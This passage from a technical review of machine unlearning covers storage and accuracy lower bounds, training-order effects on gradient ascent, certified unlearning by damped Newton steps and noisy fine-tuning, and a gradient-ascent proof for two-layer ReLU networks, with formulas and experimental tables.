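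Ridge regression has the same problem, although its loss is strongly convex. Suppose the model has one weight for each category of input, the labels are 1 or −1, and the penalty strength is 1. The weight for a category is then the sum of its labels divided by one more than the number of its examples. The weight is zero for a category with one positive and one negative example, and also for a category with two of each. Deleting a positive example changes the weight to −1/2 in the smaller category and −1/4 in the larger one. Radić and colleagues construct datasets of $n$ examples on which every fitted weight is zero, so the weights can't be used to tell which of these datasets the model was trained on. Deleting single examples exactly still requires about $0.2n$ bits of information about the dataset. Storing the sums from Cao and Yang's method would provide this information.

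Radić and colleagues have not calculated these limits for modern networks. The limits do not apply to unlearning methods that can use the retained data or a training log, but they are still relevant to many popular methods for language models, which use little more than the forget set.

### How much must the developer store?

Storage limits also apply when the unlearner can store extra information alongside the model. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) proves one such limit using a simple class of models, each of which labels one item 1 and all the others 0. Suppose there are $m+1$ items and the training data contains $m$ of them, each once or twice and always labeled 0. Then only the model that labels the missing item 1 makes no errors.

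Now suppose someone deletes one copy of an item. If a second copy remains, the model that labels this item 1 is still wrong about it, so retraining can't return that model. If there was only one copy, that model now makes no errors either, and retraining may return it. The unlearner's notes therefore have to distinguish items that appeared once from items that appeared twice. The proof uses a random shuffle of the items to show that the notes need a number of bits proportional to $m$, however the developer compresses them.

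Radić and colleagues describe a more general result that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues published in 2025. It gives a lower limit on storage that depends on the *eluder dimension* of the class of models, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. The result mainly covers exact unlearning, with an exact minimiser as the reference. Because the limit depends only on the class of models, it is the same for every algorithm used to train them.

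A developer who keeps the whole training set already stores enough information, as does anyone who is able to retrain. Keeping only part of it reduces accuracy. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) considers an unlearner that has the trained weights, the forget set and a sample of $\tilde n$ retained examples. It proves that, under certain conditions, such an unlearner must make an additional error proportional to

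$$\omega\,\Delta\,\sqrt{p/\tilde n}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of weights, $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between the ideal weights for the forget set and those for the retain set, and $\omega$ reflects how much the forget set counted in the original training. Quadrupling the sample size halves the error. This limit on statistical accuracy holds however long the unlearner runs.

### Does the order of training matter?

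Someone who wants to unlearn data from a published language model may not know the order of its training stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning can succeed without knowing that order. They studied *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on that set.

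Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. Each stage penalises movement away from the weights that the previous stage produced, so the two orders lead to different weights. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ then increases the difference between the models. If $X$ contains the inputs of the $k$ examples in the forget set and $d_t$ is the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps,

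$$d_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)^{t} d_0.$$

For a single deleted input of length 1 and a step size of 0.01, the difference in the direction of that input grows by 2% per step. It is 7 times as large after 100 steps and about 20,000 times as large after 500. Eventually, the models' predictions differ so much that at most one model can predict nearly the same outputs as a given retrained model.

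The squared-error loss in this theorem is convex, so non-convexity does not cause the two models to diverge. The theorem does not describe what happens in the first few steps. Gradient ascent on squared error does not converge, so even a single model will move far from the retrained one if the developer doesn't stop in time.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested short unlearning runs on five language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, teaching it to follow instructions, recall facts about fictitious authors, do mathematics and refuse unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would follow the same procedure in all four cases. The table shows how much the average log-probability of a refusal fell after one epoch of gradient ascent on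 the refusal data.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models used a smaller learning rate for unlearning, which helps explain their smaller changes. In every row, refusals were hardest to remove when the model had just learned them. Across all three unlearning methods, this was true for 13 of the 15 model-method combinations. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some pairs of models gave almost identical answers before unlearning and then diverged within a few steps, so testing their outputs beforehand would not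 have revealed the difference.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two wordings of the same unsafe answer, then applied unlearning to one of them. Only the targeted wording became less likely with four of the six training orders, but both did with the other two.

They did not compare any of these models with a retrained one, but models that differ this much can't all be close to the same target. Their conclusion doesn't extend to methods that use the retained data, prepare for deletion during training or rely on certified procedures.

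### Is there a lower limit on computation?

There appears to be no published proof that exact unlearning of neural networks in general must take as much computation as retraining, or even a fixed fraction of it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on unlearning and on making data hard to learn from. It states that exact unlearning typically requires retraining, but this describes current practice and is not a theorem.

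Computer scientists have proved that finding the global minimum of a network's loss is computationally hard in the worst case, even for some very small networks. This doesn't prove that exact unlearning needs as much computation as retraining, because retraining doesn't have to find the global minimum. Retraining runs SGD for a chosen number of steps and keeps whatever weights result. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, note that even idealised training may approach a solution that is not the global optimum. Exact unlearning only has to match retraining, so it never needs more computation than that, however hard it is to find the global minimum.

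To prove a lower bound on the computation needed for exact unlearning, researchers would have to show that no method can find the result of a second SGD run faster than running it, even with a complete record of an almost identical first run. The proof would also have to specify the training algorithm or require a certain accuracy, because a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same model can "unlearn" anything without any computation. Developers can also design useful learners that make deletion faster, such as SISA.

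The limit that Regehr and colleagues proved for strongly convex losses is on accuracy, not computation. Their proof constructs several data sources that differ only in a few informative examples. A permitted request can delete all of those examples, leaving only zeros. An unlearner that handles such requests correctly can't reliably tell the sources apart, so it must be inaccurate on some of them.

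*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) analyses running time for losses with a unique minimum. Its method resumes training from the old weights, then adds noise to hide the remaining error. Starting near the new minimum saves steps, but the method must get much closer to it than ordinary training would, because a large remaining error would need a lot of noise.

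The extra precision can cancel the benefit of starting closer to the minimum. Suppose retraining has to reduce the squared distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.0001, a factor of 10,000. After some unusual data is deleted, unlearning might start at 0.02 but have to reach 0.00000025, a factor of 80,000. For gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of this factor, so unlearning would take about a fifth more steps than retraining. Radić and colleagues also cite this work to support the point that removing atypical data can be harder than retraining.

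### What does a damped Newton step guarantee?

Certified unlearning doesn't require an exact match with a retrained model, so it might take less computation. For convex losses, one Newton step followed by noise is often enough. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extends this method to non-convex losses by limiting the length of the weight vector to $C$ throughout training and damping the Hessian with a constant $\lambda$ large enough to make all its eigenvalues positive.

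Let $\tilde w$ be the weights after the damped step and $w_r$ the retrained weights. If the original and retrained models both minimise their losses within the permitted region, then

$$\lVert\tilde w - w_r\rVert \le \frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $M$ limits how fast the Hessian changes and $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to training that stops early and to a faster approximation of the inverse Hessian, and both extensions add further terms. If $\Delta$ is the resulting limit on the error, the developer certifies the model by adding Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

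$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

The limit is weak. Any two weight vectors of length at most $C$ are no more than $2C$ apart, with or without a Newton step. If the loss has a flat or downward-curving direction at the trained weights, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero or negative and the formula gives more than $2C$, so the developer would get a better guarantee by skipping the Newton step and adding enough noise to cover a distance of $2C$. The formula also gives the same limit whether the request covers one example or half the dataset.

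The experiments suggest that the step achieved little. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measured distance from the retrained model was 26.5 without damping and 26.2 with a damping constant of 10,000, which makes the step so short that the weights hardly move. Over the same range, the theoretical limit on this distance fell from about 35,000 to 43.8. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a limit of 43.8 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 212 on every weight, which would destroy the network.

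The published networks kept their accuracy, so their guarantees must be far weaker than this. Zhang and colleagues do describe their certification budget as relatively loose. They also treated the smoothness constants as adjustable settings, because calculating them for a real network can be intractable, and they acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

The method was more than ten times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.0% before and after unlearning, compared with 82.4% for the retrained network. Accuracy on the forget set was 88.0% before unlearning, 87.8% afterwards and 82.7% after retraining. By this measure, the unlearned network was still much closer to the original than to the retrained one. On handwritten digits and house numbers, the results were closer to those from retraining.

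### Fine-tuning with noise

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* avoids assumptions about the shape or smoothness of the loss. Its main method has three steps:

1. Shrink the weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$.
2. Train on the retain set for $T$ steps. At each step, shorten the gradient to a length of at most $C_1$ and add Gaussian noise to every weight.
3. Continue ordinary training on the retain set without noise.

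To prove the guarantee, imagine running the procedure from the original model and from a model retrained without the forget set. After the first step, the two weight vectors are at most $2C_0$ apart. With learning rate $\gamma$, each noisy step can add at most $2\gamma C_1$ to this gap, because both gradients have limited length. The noise at each step only has to hide a fraction $1/T$ of the total gap, so it is enough to set its variance to

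$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,(C_0 + \gamma C_1 T)^2.$$

The last part of the procedure doesn't use the deleted data, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

The noise per step is smallest when $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$, which gives 200 steps for $C_0 = 20$, $C_1 = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.01. The noise at each step then has about 15% of the standard deviation that would be needed to add all the noise at once. The accumulated noise is about twice as large as that single addition, but training can repair some of the damage along the way. A version that also pulls the weights towards zero needs less noise.

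The unlearned model is compared with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. Replacing the network with pure noise would satisfy this definition perfectly, so meeting it does not ensure that the model is accurate.

The main test was to delete a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, using $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The noisy phase lasted fewer than 100 steps. In one run, this phase reduced accuracy almost to zero, and further training restored it. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach each accuracy level.

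| Target accuracy | Retraining | Single dose of noise, then training | Noisy fine-tuning, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning reached 50% accuracy in 23% fewer epochs than retraining, but adding noise just once achieved most of that saving. The advantage was smaller with a pretrained ResNet-18, where only three new layers on top needed unlearning. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 took 32 epochs instead of 34, and the unlearning guarantee relied on treating the pretrained layers as public.

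The method also becomes harder to use as networks grow. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, or $141\sigma$ for 20,000 weights and nearly $32,000\sigma$ for a billion. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, earlier certified methods for non-convex losses require a smooth loss, and one of them, Rewind-to-Delete, needs noise that grows exponentially with the smoothness constant.

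### Can a worst-case certificate save time?

Dolgova and Stich (2026) use a thought experiment in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* to explain why the savings are so small. The proof for noisy fine-tuning assumes only that both starting points have length at most $C_0$, so it applies to any two starting points within that bound, including a network with random weights.

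Suppose that $T$ noisy steps from the trained network reach some target accuracy 99% of the time. Under a certificate with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the same steps from random weights can fail at most $e \times 1\%$ of the time, or about 2.7%. These steps would therefore train a network from scratch, so they can't take much less time than the fastest retraining method. The developer then can't have both a reliably accurate result and a large saving over that method.

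Dolgova and Stich describe this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility. The argument holds only if the developer fixes the number of steps in advance, whatever the starting point, and if accepting a slightly higher failure rate would not make retraining much faster.

The same reasoning applies to the epochs in the table, because ordinary training after the noisy phase preserves the guarantee. If the certificate is valid, the noisy procedure must work almost as reliably from random weights as from the trained network. For example, if it never reaches 40% accuracy in ten epochs from random weights, it can do so at most about 63% of the time from the trained network. Much of the measured saving may therefore arise because the noisy procedure gives training a better starting point than the usual random weights, not because of what the original network had learned.

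A large saving therefore requires the trained and retrained models to be close together. Strong convexity guarantees this for small requests, but no comparable theorem covers neural networks in general. Dolgova and Stich instead estimate the distance by experiment. They train ten pairs of networks with the same starting weights and data order, one network in each pair on the original data and the other with some examples replaced. They then set the noise according to a conservative estimate of the distance between paired networks, instead of the maximum $2C_0$.

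The resulting certificate holds only if the estimate is large enough, and ten pairs are too few to establish this with much confidence. Even if the developer uses the largest of the ten distances as the estimate, the next pair's distance has about a one in eleven chance of exceeding it. That is far above the failure probability of $\delta = 10^{-5}$ used in these experiments. The developer also needs new measurements for deletion requests very different from those already measured.

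They also change how noise is added to the network. They divide the weight space into $k$ perpendicular subspaces and add noise to one at a time, while the rest of the network stays fixed. In one of their tests, standard noisy fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps did not restore it.

Dividing the privacy budget between $k$ subspaces would normally require more noise in each. But the distance that the noise must hide within each subspace is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, so the two effects cancel and the noise on each weight keeps the same variance. Each step adds noise to fewer weights, which reduces the total. For the paper's digit classifier, which has 4.36 million weights, using ten subspaces reduces the length of the noise vector at each step from about $2,090\sigma$ to $660\sigma$.

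Accuracy fell less during unlearning and recovered better afterwards. When Dolgova and Stich deleted one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.4% after unlearning and 86.1% after retraining. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. The unlearning time can't include the paired training runs used for calibration, though developers could reuse the calibration measurements for similar requests.

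### A proof for two-layer networks

For some two-layer ReLU networks, Melamed and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient ascent can approximately remove an example. They rely on an earlier result about networks that train for a long time with a logistic loss. Once such a network classifies its training data well enough, the direction of its weight vector approaches a solution of the form

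$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_w f(w, x_i),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is a label of 1 or −1, and each $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive. The sum has a separate term for each example, so an ascent step of the right length can subtract the deleted example's term.

Suppose a linear classifier has two training inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with the label 1. The shortest weight vector that gives an output of at least 1 for both is $(1,1)$, the sum of the inputs. Subtracting the second input leaves $(1,0)$, the solution for the first input alone. This works because the inputs are perpendicular, so removing one doesn't change the output for the other. In a ReLU network, the subtraction can also switch units on or off for the retained examples. The proof shows that a tiny correction to the weights would restore the original pattern of on and off units, so the unlearned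 weights lie close to weights that satisfy the required conditions.

The theorem requires almost perpendicular inputs. With $m$ examples of length about 1 and $n$ units, the inner product of any two inputs can be at most $0.01/(4mn)$. For 10 examples and 100 units, the limit is 0.0000025. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, so they would need about 160 billion dimensions to meet this limit. Melamed and colleagues tested the method with 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions and found that steps much longer or shorter than the calculated length gave worse results. They also extended the proof to forget sets with several examples, using a suitable coefficient for each gradient.

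Their definition of success is weaker than exact unlearning because the unlearned weights only have to point in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution for the retained data. For a linear classifier, there is only one such direction in the limit of long training, so the result must be close to what retraining would give, but a ReLU network can have several, and retraining might lead to a different one.
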